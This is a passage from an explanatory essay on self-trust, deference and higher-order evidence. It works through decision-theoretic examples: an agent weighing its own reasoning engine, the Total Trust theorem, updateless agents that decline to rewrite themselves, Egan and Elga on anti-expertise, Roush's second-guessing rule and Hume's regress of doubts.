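5q − 1,000(1 − q) − 1 = 1,005q − 1,001

Guessing costs almost nothing and is right half the time, so it is worth (5 − 1,000)/2 = −497.5. Using the engine is better than guessing if q is above 503.5/1,005, or about 0.501. If the agent can also leave both boxes shut, which is worth 0, using the engine is the best option only if q is above 1,001/1,005, or about 0.996.

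An agent that puts q at 0.99 expects to lose about 6 by using its engine. It should still use the engine if it has to open a box, but it should leave both boxes shut if it is allowed to. It has the same opinion of itself in both situations, so whether its distrust stops it from acting depends on what else it can do.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the wrong box loses only 10, running the engine beats leaving the boxes shut once q is above 11/15, or about 0.73. Even reasoning that an agent fully trusts may not be worth doing. If one box is worth 5 and the other 4, an engine that is certainly right yields 5 − 1 = 4, while guessing yields 4.5 on average.

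For a single pair of boxes, only the agent's average estimate of q matters. Suppose it thinks its engine is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss. Then q is 0.75, and it leaves the boxes shut. But if it expects many more pairs, it can first try the engine on ten harmless pairs whose contents it can check. An engine no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. An engine that passes is almost certainly perfect, so q rises to about 0.9995 and each later pair is worth about 3.5. The test lowers the agent's payoff by 10 and the engine has about an even chance of passing, so the test is worthwhile if at least six more pairs are coming. This assumes that the practice pairs are like the real ones and that a bad engine's errors are independent of one another.

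### Total Trust

The number q describes the engine for only one kind of decision. Most judges, whether people, programs or an agent's own later opinions, have degrees of belief about many things, and we might want to know when to rely on them whatever the decision.

In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues compare deferring to a judge with granting a power of attorney. Someone faces a choice among finitely many options and doesn't know the judge's degrees of belief. She can pick an option herself or let the judge pick the one with the highest expected value given the judge's degrees of belief. She "values" the judge if, for every such choice, she expects at least as much value from letting the judge pick as from any option she could pick herself.

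Their main theorem is that she values a judge exactly when she totally trusts it. Total Trust requires that for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the judge's expectation of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. For example, if she learned that a forecaster expects at least ten millimetres of rain, she would expect at least ten millimetres too. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be.

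One half of the theorem, that she will want to keep some decision for herself if Total Trust fails, is easy to see. Suppose that on learning that the forecaster expects at least ten millimetres, she would expect only eight, and that the choice is between a coin for every millimetre that falls and a fixed sum just under ten coins. The forecaster would take the coins per millimetre in exactly those cases where she would prefer the fixed sum, so she does better to take the fixed sum herself than to let the forecaster choose. The other half, that she will want to keep a decision only if Total Trust fails, is harder to prove.

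The principle has to cover every quantity, not just the probability of every statement. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer. There are three possible worlds, and a bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The person's probabilities for the three worlds are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26. The judge's probabilities depend on which world is actual:

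| Actual world | Judge's probabilities | What the judge expects from the bet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Second | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The judge takes the bet in every world, so the person would rather decide for herself. Yet whenever she learns that the judge gives a statement at least a certain probability, she does too. The same holds for conditional probabilities. Agreeing with a judge about each statement in this way is therefore not enough to justify letting the judge decide.

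Total Trust is also a belief about reliability. The paper proves that a person totally trusts a judge exactly when she expects its estimates to be at least as accurate as hers on every reasonable way of scoring them. A way of scoring is reasonable here if everyone who uses it expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular number. The equivalence would fail if we allowed only the familiar score based on squared errors.

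### An agent unsure of its own opinion

Reflection is the principle that we should adopt whatever credence the judge turns out to have. It fails when the judge is unsure of its own credences. Once we learn exactly what they are, we know something the judge doesn't, so we shouldn't simply copy them. Total Trust avoids this problem, so it can apply to an agent that is unsure of its own credences.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, a and b. The agent's credence in a is 0.8 in world a and 0.2 in world b. So in world a, the agent gives probability 0.8 to its credence in a being 0.8, and probability 0.2 to its being 0.2. It is like a person who finds out how confident she is only when she has to bet. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses similar models for a different person, who knows that her credence in a claim is 0.7 but thinks her evidence may support only 0.6.

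Suppose we offer the agent a bet that wins 1 in world a and loses 1 in world b. It can commit in advance to betting or to declining, or it can leave the decision to whatever credences it has, which would make it bet in a and decline in b. In world a, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 from leaving the decision to its credences, and only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from committing to bet. Being unsure of its opinion therefore gives it no reason to stop acting on that opinion.

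If we reverse the two credences, the agent's credence in a is 0.2 in world a and 0.8 in world b. This agent declines the bet when it would win and takes it when it would lose. The table shows what each agent expects from the three policies, and what an outsider who thinks both worlds equally likely expects.

| Whose credences decide | Who is estimating | Leave it to the credences | Always bet | Always decline |
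|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | The agent, in a | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| First agent | The agent, in b | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| First agent | The outsider | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed agent | The agent, in a | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Reversed agent | The agent, in b | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reversed agent | The outsider | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The outsider would take the decision away from the reversed agent. If the agent had to bet on either a or b, it would pick the losing side every time, and the outsider would expect to lose 1. Dorst and colleagues use this case to show that some principles of deference are too weak. The outsider's credence in a is one half, which is also the average of the two credences the agent might have, so a principle that only requires these to match doesn't rule out deferring to the agent.

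The reversed agent also prefers to rewrite itself so that its credences no longer determine its decision, but this wouldn't help, because it would choose the rewrite using those same credences. In world a it would rewrite itself to decline, which its credence of 0.2 would have made it do anyway. In world b it would rewrite itself to bet and lose, as it would have without the rewrite. To gain anything, the agent would have to make the change before it formed these beliefs, or leave the change to someone with better ones.

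A bookmaker can exploit a person who expects to become like the reversed agent. While she still thinks a and b equally likely, he sells her a ticket for 10 coins that pays 100 if b is actual. Later he offers her a bet that wins 100 coins in a and loses 100 in b. In world a she declines the bet and loses the 10 coins she paid for the ticket. In world b she accepts the bet and loses 100 coins on it, which leaves her down 10 after her profit of 90 on the ticket. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can arrange bets that exploit a person in this way exactly when she doesn't value her later opinions.

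Even the first agent isn't a good judge for everyone. Suppose an outsider is 90 per cent confident of a, and someone offers a bet that wins 1 in a and loses 5 in b. The outsider expects to gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but the agent would decline in both worlds, since even a credence of 0.8 in a gives an expected value of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. One can totally trust a judge only if one's own probabilities are an average of those the judge might have.

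Total Trust also doesn't settle whether the benefit of consulting a judge outweighs the resources it takes. In world a, leaving the decision to its credences is worth 0.2 more to the first agent than simply betting. If consulting them meant losing 0.3, the agent would do better to simply bet. Under the theorem, a judge also counts as trustworthy if its decisions would be exactly as good as one's own, and the agent with the deduction engine would have no reason to use energy on such a judge.

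### Relying on a judge one would correct

Someone can know that a judge is wrong in a predictable way and still do better by letting the judge decide. The forum post *local trust* gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster whose confidence in rain is always 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent. If you learn that she is at least 75 per cent confident, your probability of rain becomes 75 per cent. But if you learn that she is exactly 75 per cent confident, it becomes only 70 per cent, because you think she is overconfident at that level.

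Suppose a bet wins 28 coins if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, and Alice takes it whenever she is at least 75 per cent confident of rain. When she is exactly 75 per cent confident, you put the chance of rain at only 70 per cent, so you would expect to lose 2 coins (0.7 × 28 − 0.3 × 72) and would decline. But if you have to decide whether to let her choose before you hear her forecast, you have to include the days when she is certain and right. You expect rain on 75 per cent of the days when she bets, which gives an average gain of 3 coins a day (0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 72). It is therefore better to let her choose, unless you can hear her forecast first and decide using your own corrected probability.

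A judge can also be far too cautious and still make decisions worth having. A commenter explaining the example describes a forecaster who says 60 per cent when it is certain to rain and 40 per cent when it is certain not to. The forecaster is poorly calibrated, but a person who started at 50 per cent would rather bet on these forecasts than on her own opinion.

The post calls this local trust because it concerns one subject. For example, you can rely on Alice about rain but ignore her on share prices. Even if the judge is completely sure of its own opinions, Total Trust can hold for a single subject where Reflection fails. Dorst and colleagues leave open whether the theorem about decisions carries over fully to single subjects.

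Some agents can give only a range for their confidence. An agent that can say only that q is between 0.99 and 0.999 knows that using its engine is better than guessing, but not whether it is better than leaving the boxes shut. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) adapts Total Trust to agents with such ranges. In a weak version, if the agent learns that the judge finds a gamble attractive, it doesn't want the opposite gamble. Molinari also proves that such an agent, provided it has ruled nothing out, trusts its future self after it learns which of several possibilities is true.

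### When an expected-value maximiser leaves itself alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting another agent, or its own later self, if it doesn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They sketch three theorems about agents that maximise expected value.

These agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its present observations. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that pays on heads has an expected gain of (100 − 10)/2 = $45. An ordinary maximiser refuses to pay once it has seen heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself, even if it thinks all its beliefs are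 excellent. An updateless agent pays on heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. If only its outward behaviour affects the result, this agent never prefers to rewrite itself. But it has no later decisions to trust, because it has already made them all. The second and third theorems concern an agent that chooses each response separately. The second assumes that if some overall plan is at least as good as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each step of that plan at least as good as the step it actually takes. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

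The third theorem replaces it with five assumptions. Suppose the agent is waiting for the courier's boxes and could rewrite itself tonight so that it opens the left box tomorrow.

- Limited Self-Modification: a rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't another rewrite.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: rewriting itself to open the left box is worth the same as only pretending to rewrite itself and then opening the left box anyway. Nobody rewards or punishes the rewrite itself.
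- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent considers every pair consisting of an act tonight and an act tomorrow. It expects at least as much from "tomorrow I do my part of whichever pair I estimate to be best" as from the best pair it can name.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the act it will estimate to be best tomorrow, considered alone, is also tomorrow's part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever it estimates to be best, though it may not know what that is.

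Action Coordination rules out traps like this one. An agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and presses again. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability p, green is worth 10(1 − p) and red is worth 5p, so it presses red whenever p is above two thirds. It would then have a good reason to rewrite itself to press green.

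With the five assumptions, the agent can reason about tomorrow's boxes as follows:

1. Rewriting myself to open the left box is worth the same as doing something ordinary tonight and opening the left box anyway. (By fairness.)
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of acts I can name, with an ordinary act tonight.
3. That pair is worth no more than my best ordinary act tonight together with tomorrow's part of whichever pair I estimate to be best. (By faith.)
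4. Tomorrow's part is the act I will estimate to be best when I consider it alone. (By coordination.)
5. I will do that act anyway. (By knowledge of my decision procedure.)
6. So rewriting myself is worth no more than my best ordinary act tonight.

The agent doesn't need to predict which box it will open. Line 3 is the bridge principle because it lets the agent infer from "my estimates will rank this act highest" that "this act will be at least as good as any I can name now". The other assumptions about the agent's beliefs concern only which act it will do.

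Suppose the agent expects 3 from opening the left box and 1 from opening the right one, but is so unsure of its estimates that it thinks it is equally likely to rank either box first tomorrow. If its ranking is independent of the contents, it expects only 2 from opening whichever box it ranks first, so it lacks faith in its estimates and would rather force itself to open the left box. Faith in Joint Argmax has much the same form as valuing a judge, with the agent's own estimates as the judge and the comparison limited to the decisions in question. An agent that totally trusted its estimates would therefore have this faith, at least where its choice of act is not evidence about the world.

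Demski and colleagues think the assumption is rather strong. It requires the agent to expect that an act it can't yet identify will be worth at least as much as the best one it can name, which goes beyond the trivial fact that the best act achieves the best result. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean principle, because the agent needn't foresee its acts but must estimate their quality as well as if it did. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 work on self-referential probabilities would allow this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

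The other restrictions are also severe, since every rewrite changes only one response and always works as intended. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could allow larger rewrites, but not unlimited ones, because an agent that learns from experience can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

An updateless agent also has to obey its own earliest beliefs, which are a particularly doubtful judge. In a logical inductor, these beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to think. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has learned since, unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose the predictor's coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay only if its probability of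 heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to apply this to what an agent learns by thinking.

### Agents that choose badly

In the third theorem, the agent is certain that it will choose whatever it estimates to be best. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study what can happen to agents that sometimes fail to do this. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a perfect maximiser loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, if it judges each rewrite by its present goals and foresees the consequences.

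In the model, the agent chooses an act at each step and also the program it will run at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, which is below 1, so the whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). The work by Tětek and colleagues is entirely theoretical. They proved limits on how much an agent can lose in the worst case from four kinds of error: choosing acts that are slightly worse than the best, having slightly wrong goals, having slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and discounting the future too heavily.

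Only the first error can grow over time. If an agent's choices at the start cost it at most ε compared with the best it could do, the value it has lost by step t, looking forward from that step, can be as large as

ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup>

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This is because the agent hardly counts losses that lie far in the future. A loss of δ at step t is worth only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ to it now, so an agent that is careless about small losses today can adopt a program that will be terrible later.

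For example, if γ is 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. Some agents come close to these figures. An agent that chooses perfectly, but whose probabilities for what it will see next are always off by up to 0.01, can lose up to about 1.65. That is more than the early losses above, but the limit is the same at every step, and the same for an agent that can't rewrite itself. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs never adopts a program that looks worse to it, and its later versions keep the same nearly correct beliefs.

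In this model, the ability to rewrite itself is less dangerous for an agent that doubts its beliefs than for one that doubts its ability to pick the best option. The model assumes that the errors in the agent's beliefs stay small in every situation, that it can rewrite itself without limit and that no person corrects it. Tětek and colleagues point out that their figures are worst cases and don't imply that every such agent would do this badly, but they still worry about possible exponential decline in the long term.

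The careless agent has little reason to worry, because by its own measure it never loses more than 0.01. Its designers have much more reason to worry if they built it to do well over the long term and made it discount the future only to keep the calculations manageable.

The agents in the model don't know how large their errors are. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that could reason about its own limitations would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They note that this knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when deciding what to do about its limitations.

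## How much self-distrust a belief can survive

The navigator can keep her verdict about the bar if she thinks one in ten such verdicts are wrong, but not if she thinks four in five are. The limit depends on how confident she is and how well she knows her own beliefs.

### Moore's paradox

In the 1940s the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Yet both halves of the sentence could be true, because people forget films. A friend could sensibly say that Moore went to the pictures but doesn't believe he did, and the statement becomes absurd only when Moore makes it about himself.

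The same goes for beliefs that nobody says aloud. Suppose the navigator believed "the bar is deep enough, and I don't believe that it is". She would believe the first half, which makes the second half false. The sentence could be true, but not while she believes it. If she noticed that she believed the first half, she would contradict herself. Smullyan's conceited reasoner ended up in this position when he believed that the native was a knight and also believed that he didn't believe it.

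Moore's paradox has a second version, "p, and I believe that p is false". The agent that proves its own inconsistency has a belief of this kind. It believes that 0 ≠ 1, and also that it believes 0 = 1. It remains consistent only because the second belief is false.

"The bar is deep enough, and my belief that it is comes from an unreliable process" is different, because both halves can be true while the navigator believes them. A process that often goes wrong may have gone right this time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "There is a cat in the distance and I am severely near-sighted." The statement is consistent, but it sounds odd if the speaker is judging by sight and doesn't mean the second half to qualify the first. Her poor eyesight should have made her less sure about the cat. So a belief can survive some distrust of its source, but the distrust limits how confident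 the believer can be.

### The limit on thinking oneself wrong

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between learning that a faculty such as memory or eyesight is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth very well, and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken someone can reasonably think she is about a subject.

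The simplest limit follows from arithmetic. Suppose the navigator's credence that the bar is deep enough is 0.9, and she is certain that this is her credence. She must then give "I am confident and wrong" the same probability as "the bar is too shallow", which is only 0.1.

Suppose she says she gives a probability of 0.3 to being confident and wrong. In that case the bar is too shallow, so her probability that it is too shallow must be at least 0.3, and her credence that it is deep enough can be at most 0.7. Unless she is incoherent, either her credence has already fallen or she was mistaken in thinking it was 0.9.

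The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about p if she either believes p when it is false or doesn't believe it when it is true. The second possibility gives the navigator slightly more room for self-doubt if she isn't sure whether she is confident that the bar is deep enough. Say she is 95 per cent sure that she is. She can then give a probability of at most 0.05 to "I am not confident, and the bar is deep enough", so she can give at most 0.15 to being an anti-expert about it. This limit is lower if she knows her own beliefs better.

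On a yes-or-no question, a person's verdict is the answer she thinks more likely. If she knows what her verdict is, she can't think it more likely wrong than right. But she can be almost certain that some of her verdicts are wrong. If she is 90 per cent confident of each of a hundred verdicts, she expects ten mistakes, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance that she has made none is about 1 in 38,000. David Makinson described a similar case in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), where an author stands by every statement in his book and apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain. However, a person with a hundred verdicts can't coherently expect more than fifty of them to be wrong.

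### Reversing one's conclusions

An agent that knows its "yes" verdicts about sandbars are wrong four times in five might try to reverse them. When its calculation gives "yes", it concludes "no" and steers away. It thinks that conclusions reached this way are right four times in five, so it no longer thinks that its conclusions are mostly false, only that the calculation's "yes" answers are. It uses those answers as evidence, as a sailor might use a compass that he knows points south. If it tried to reverse whatever it concluded, it would have to turn "no" back into "yes", then "yes" into "no", and so on without end.

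A person can therefore believe that a hunch, an instrument or her own earlier thinking is mostly wrong, but not that her final verdicts are. This may explain part of Bommarito's disagreement with Egan and Elga. Bommarito's *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (2010) describes cases where real people become more rational by believing themselves to be anti-experts. Such a belief can be useful. Christensen remarks in *Rationality for the Self-Aware* that he has learned not to trust his intuitive thinking about driving directions, and someone who believes this about himself will look at a map. That person is coherent as long as he doesn't also believe what his intuition suggests.

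Real people don't always have a settled opinion to which the limit could apply. *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (Elga 2005) discusses the common tendency of people to think they are friendlier, or better drivers, than they are. People who learn about this bias should lower their opinion of themselves, but they generally don't. Elga suggests that they can ease the tension by wavering between a corrected opinion when they reflect and an uncorrected one the rest of the time.

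In some cases, though, no correction seems to work. Philosophers imagine a neurologist who learns that a device is controlling her brain. It puts her brain in a certain state S if her credence that it is in S is below one half, and keeps it out of S otherwise. She has watched the device work on many other people and has every reason to think it works on her. Her brain is therefore in S exactly when she thinks it probably isn't. This is a physical version of the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half", and if she knows exactly what her credence is, she can't settle on any value for it.

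Egan and Elga think a rational person should stay coherent, know her own beliefs well and not believe that she is an anti-expert. But the neurologist would then have to ignore excellent evidence about the device, and some philosophers think she should believe the evidence even if this makes her incoherent. If she can give up some self-knowledge, she could have a credence in S so close to one half that she can't tell which side it is on, as a logical inductor does. She could then coherently believe that she is an anti-expert about S, because she wouldn't know which mistake she was making.

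Egan and Elga expect that, in ordinary cases, a person will conclude that she *has been* an anti-expert and revise the belief. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia article, that a fault in her earlier self gives her no reason to change what she thinks now. This seems too strong, since much of what people believe now comes from earlier thinking. The sleepless doctor's confidence in her diagnosis comes from her earlier reasoning, so a fault in that reasoning is a reason to reconsider.

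Roush's better objection is that Egan and Elga don't explain how large the revision should be. They discuss a man whose memory for students' names is getting worse. He is 99 per cent sure that a student is called Sarah if he ignores the decline, and 90 per cent sure if he allows for it. Then he overhears someone calling her Kate. If he is twenty times as likely to hear this when her name isn't Sarah, his confidence falls to about 83 per cent in the first case and 31 per cent in the second. Allowing for his bad memory makes him more open to correction, as it should. But the calculation assumes the 90 per cent figure rather than deriving it from the decline in his memory.

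### A rule for second-guessing

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, proposes a rule that supplies the figure. Credence in a statement should move to the rate at which such statements are true when one holds the credence one holds. In symbols,

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

where P stands for the person's credences and PR for objective probability, which we can think of here as a long-run rate. The part with PR describes her reliability: when she believes q to degree x, q is true with probability y.

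Take a witness who saw a murder at close range and is 95 per cent sure that John did it. She then reads psychologists' research on witnesses who saw something traumatic and are as sure as she is. Suppose it finds that they are right only 70 per cent of the time. By Roush's rule, she should reason like this:

1. My credence that John did it is 0.95.
2. When a witness like me has a credence of 0.95, she is right with probability 0.70.
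3. So the objective probability that John did it is 0.70.
4. My credence should match what I take the objective probability to be.
5. So my credence that John did it should be 0.70.

Line 4 is a version of the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980. For example, if someone knows that a coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should be 0.70.

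What the witness saw still matters once she knows about the research, because it made her 95 per cent sure, and her level of confidence determines which part of the research applies to her. If witnesses who are only 60 per cent sure turn out to be right 80 per cent of the time, a hesitant witness should become more confident. How far our witness should adjust also depends on how likely she thinks it is that the research applies to her. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it does, and that otherwise her confidence is just right, her credence should be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75.

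To make room for this rule, Roush gives up two standard assumptions about ideal Bayesian reasoners, who represent their beliefs as probabilities and revise them in response to evidence. The first is that they are certain, and right, about what all their credences are. She argues that rationality can't require this, because what someone believes is an empirical matter, like the number of people with swine flu. The second is that they respect their own credences unconditionally, so that, given that her credence is 0.95, the witness would keep it at 0.95 whatever else she learned about its reliability. Roush keeps this Self-Respect principle only for people who have no other relevant information about probabilities.

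This was controversial among specialists. Roush thanks the probability theorists Brian Skyrms and Teddy Seidenfeld for their patience "despite believing that I am incoherent".

The assumption of perfect self-knowledge does conflict with the rule. Suppose the witness is certain, and right, that her credence is 0.95, and is also certain of the 70 per cent figure. Conditioning on something she is already certain of changes nothing, so her conditional credence is still 0.95, but the rule requires 0.70.

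A little uncertainty doesn't save the belief, though. If she is 99 per cent sure of each of these two facts, she is at least 98 per cent sure of both together. If she also satisfies the rule, her credence that John did it can be at most

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.706

So she can't stay 95 per cent sure without breaking the rule. Roush accepts this. She thinks someone who stays 95 per cent sure is still coherent but violates the Principal Principle. Roush therefore disagrees with Egan and Elga about whether this kind of self-doubt is incoherent, but all three agree that the confident belief shouldn't last.

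### Objections to the rule

Lewis's principle is about chance, and whether John did it is no longer a matter of chance. Roush needs the principle to hold for other objective probabilities too, such as the rate at which similar witnesses are right, and this rate depends on which witnesses count as similar. Witnesses who saw a stranger might be right 60 per cent of the time, and those who saw the face in daylight 85 per cent. Roush answers that the witness should use her best estimate of her own reliability, given everything she knows about how she reached her judgement. This is sensible, but the estimate is another judgement that the witness could get wrong.

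Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz raise a different problem with a simpler rule, that everyone should be exactly as confident as they are reliable. Anton and Ana have the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that it supports q, while Ana mistakenly concludes that q is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60 per cent of the time. Under the simpler rule, each should be 60 per cent confident of their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning makes no difference to how confident he should be.

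Sliwa and Horowitz prefer a rule that gives both Ana and Anton a credence of 0.6 in q, because the evidence supports q. But Ana can't follow this rule, since she thinks the evidence supports the opposite. She can follow Roush's rule, which starts from the credence she has. However, if she and Anton were equally sure to begin with and have the same track record, Roush's rule also leaves them 60 per cent confident of opposite conclusions. It corrects Ana's excess confidence, but she still favours the conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

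The rule works least well for deduction. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, so they leave no room for doubt about whether a conclusion really follows. Christensen gives the example of Amelia, a pilot who passes the time on a flight with a puzzle. A reliable friend has told her two facts:

A: Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't.
B: Either Kayla was born in May, or both Layla and Lola were.

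Amelia works out that if Karla was born in May, Layla was too. If Karla was born in May, then by A Kayla wasn't, so by B both Layla and Lola were. Then Amelia notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen, which impairs this kind of reasoning without making the pilot feel any different. She has no reason to doubt her friend, so she is still 98 per cent sure that A and B are both true. But suppose she is now only 70 per cent sure of her conclusion.

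This is incoherent, because the conclusion is true whenever A and B are, and a bookmaker can exploit it. He sells her a ticket for 98 coins that pays 100 if A and B are both true, and he buys a ticket from her for 70 coins that pays 100 if her conclusion is true. These trades leave her 28 coins down. If A and B are both true, the two payouts cancel. Otherwise her ticket pays nothing, and she owes him another 100 coins if her conclusion is true.

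Christensen still thinks losing confidence is more rational than trusting reasoning that is probably impaired. He accepts that Amelia's beliefs are then imperfect, and sees this as a natural result of being able to examine one's own thinking. The agent with the deduction engine asks only mathematical questions, so doubting the engine would put the agent in Amelia's position. To avoid this kind of incoherence, the agent would need a looser standard, such as the one logical inductors meet.

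### Doubts about doubts

If the research is accurate, the witness can stop once she has lowered her credence to 0.70, because people who make the same correction are right 70 per cent of the time. The rule may seem to require a further cut, to 0.60 and perhaps lower, if witnesses who are 70 per cent sure are right only 60 per cent of the time. But those witnesses are 70 per cent sure because of what they saw, while she has already corrected a higher figure.

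David Hume thought that such corrections never stop by themselves. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argues that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so nobody should be completely certain of a long calculation. An accountant who has added up a column of figures should allow for her occasional slips. Suppose this leaves her 90 per cent confident of the sum. That figure is also a judgement made by her fallible mind, so she should allow for error in it too, then for error in that second correction, and so on without end. Hume held that each new doubt weakens the original belief and that nothing finite can survive being reduced infinitely many times, so the result should be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

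If each doubt multiplies her confidence by 0.9, her confidence falls quickly. Ten doubts multiply it by about 0.35, twenty by 0.12 and fifty by 0.005.

But multiplying is a mistake, because an estimate of reliability can be too low as well as too high. If the accountant considers 85 and 95 per cent equally likely, her confidence in the sum is the average, which is still 90 per cent. Multiplying by 0.9 again would be right only if the sum were certain to be wrong whenever her estimate was, but she may have added this column correctly even if she has misjudged how often she slips.

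The multiplication also conflicts with the laws of probability. Nine further doubts would reduce her credence that the sum is right from 0.9 to 0.35 and, by the same reasoning, her credence that it is wrong from 0.1 to 0.04. These credences add up to only 0.39, but they should add up to 1 because the sum must be either right or wrong.

Her doubts don't always cancel out. She might learn that accountants tend to overrate themselves, and so have reason to lower her figure. But even endless reductions need not take it to zero. If the first reduction is 0.02 and each later one is half the one before, they add up to 0.04, and her figure never falls below 0.86. Checking can also raise confidence. Hume himself observed that a mathematician grows more confident of a new proof each time he goes over it, and more still when his friends approve.

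A defender of Hume could say that each doubt makes the accountant's opinion vaguer rather than lower. The accountant might start with a range of 85 to 95 per cent, widen it to 75 to 100, and continue until she has no opinion at all. The point about averages doesn't rule this out, but she needs a reason to widen the range each time, and her reasons soon run out. She can learn from past audits how often she slips, and perhaps from a check of those audits how far to trust them, but she has no records about her tenth doubt. Christensen argues that rationality requires people to respect strong evidence of their own unreliability, but not to justify all their thinking without relying on any of it.

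Some people get caught in something like Hume's regress. Roush cites psychological research showing that people who chronically doubt their own judgement are more indecisive and anxious than others, and more likely to change their opinions when they hear someone else's. They are no less intelligent. She thinks they take a reasonable response to fallibility too far.

Hume himself answered that nobody can follow the argument to its end. Nature has made us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel", so we keep believing things whether or not we can refute the sceptic. After one or two corrections, he thought, the reasoning becomes so strained that it hardly affects what we believe. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought, since his argument would otherwise have destroyed belief.

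This explains why people keep their beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to. An agent without human nature would need some other way to keep its beliefs if its program made it review every estimate and multiply by 0.9 each time. The register agent doesn't need one, because its action rule never requires it to assess how reliable its proofs are.

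## Whether rationality requires the two levels to agree

The witness who reads research about witnesses and the doctor who realises how long she has been awake both get evidence about their own thinking, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with a pilot called Aisha, who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer to degree 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is the answer they support. Then she checks her altitude and realises that, like Amelia, she may be short of oxygen without feeling any different. Pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time.

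It would be reckless of Aisha to set out across the Pacific now, so it seems she should no longer be confident about the fuel. But the altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel she has. The gauges and maps are unchanged, and a colleague reading the same figures on the ground would have no reason to doubt the result. So Aisha's evidence still seems to support her conclusion as strongly as before.

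Ordinary evidence can also undermine a belief without being evidence that it is false. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall has less reason to think the wall is red, but she can still see that she judged well before she knew about the light. Aisha, by contrast, has to doubt that the figures ever supported her conclusion. She can't argue that the figures show she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that her brain must therefore be working, because that argument relies on the calculation she has reason to doubt.

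Many philosophers think she should set the calculation aside and ask what to expect of a pilot in her position. Half of such pilots reach the answer that the evidence supports and half reach the opposite one, so her confidence that she has enough fuel should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Roush's rule gives the same figure. Others think she should ignore the warning and stay confident that she has enough fuel and that her reasoning is sound. A third group, the "level-splitters", think she should stay confident that she has enough fuel but doubt that her evidence supports this.

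The level-splitters' advice leads to epistemic akrasia, which the enkratic requirement forbids:

Don't believe p while believing that your evidence doesn't support p.

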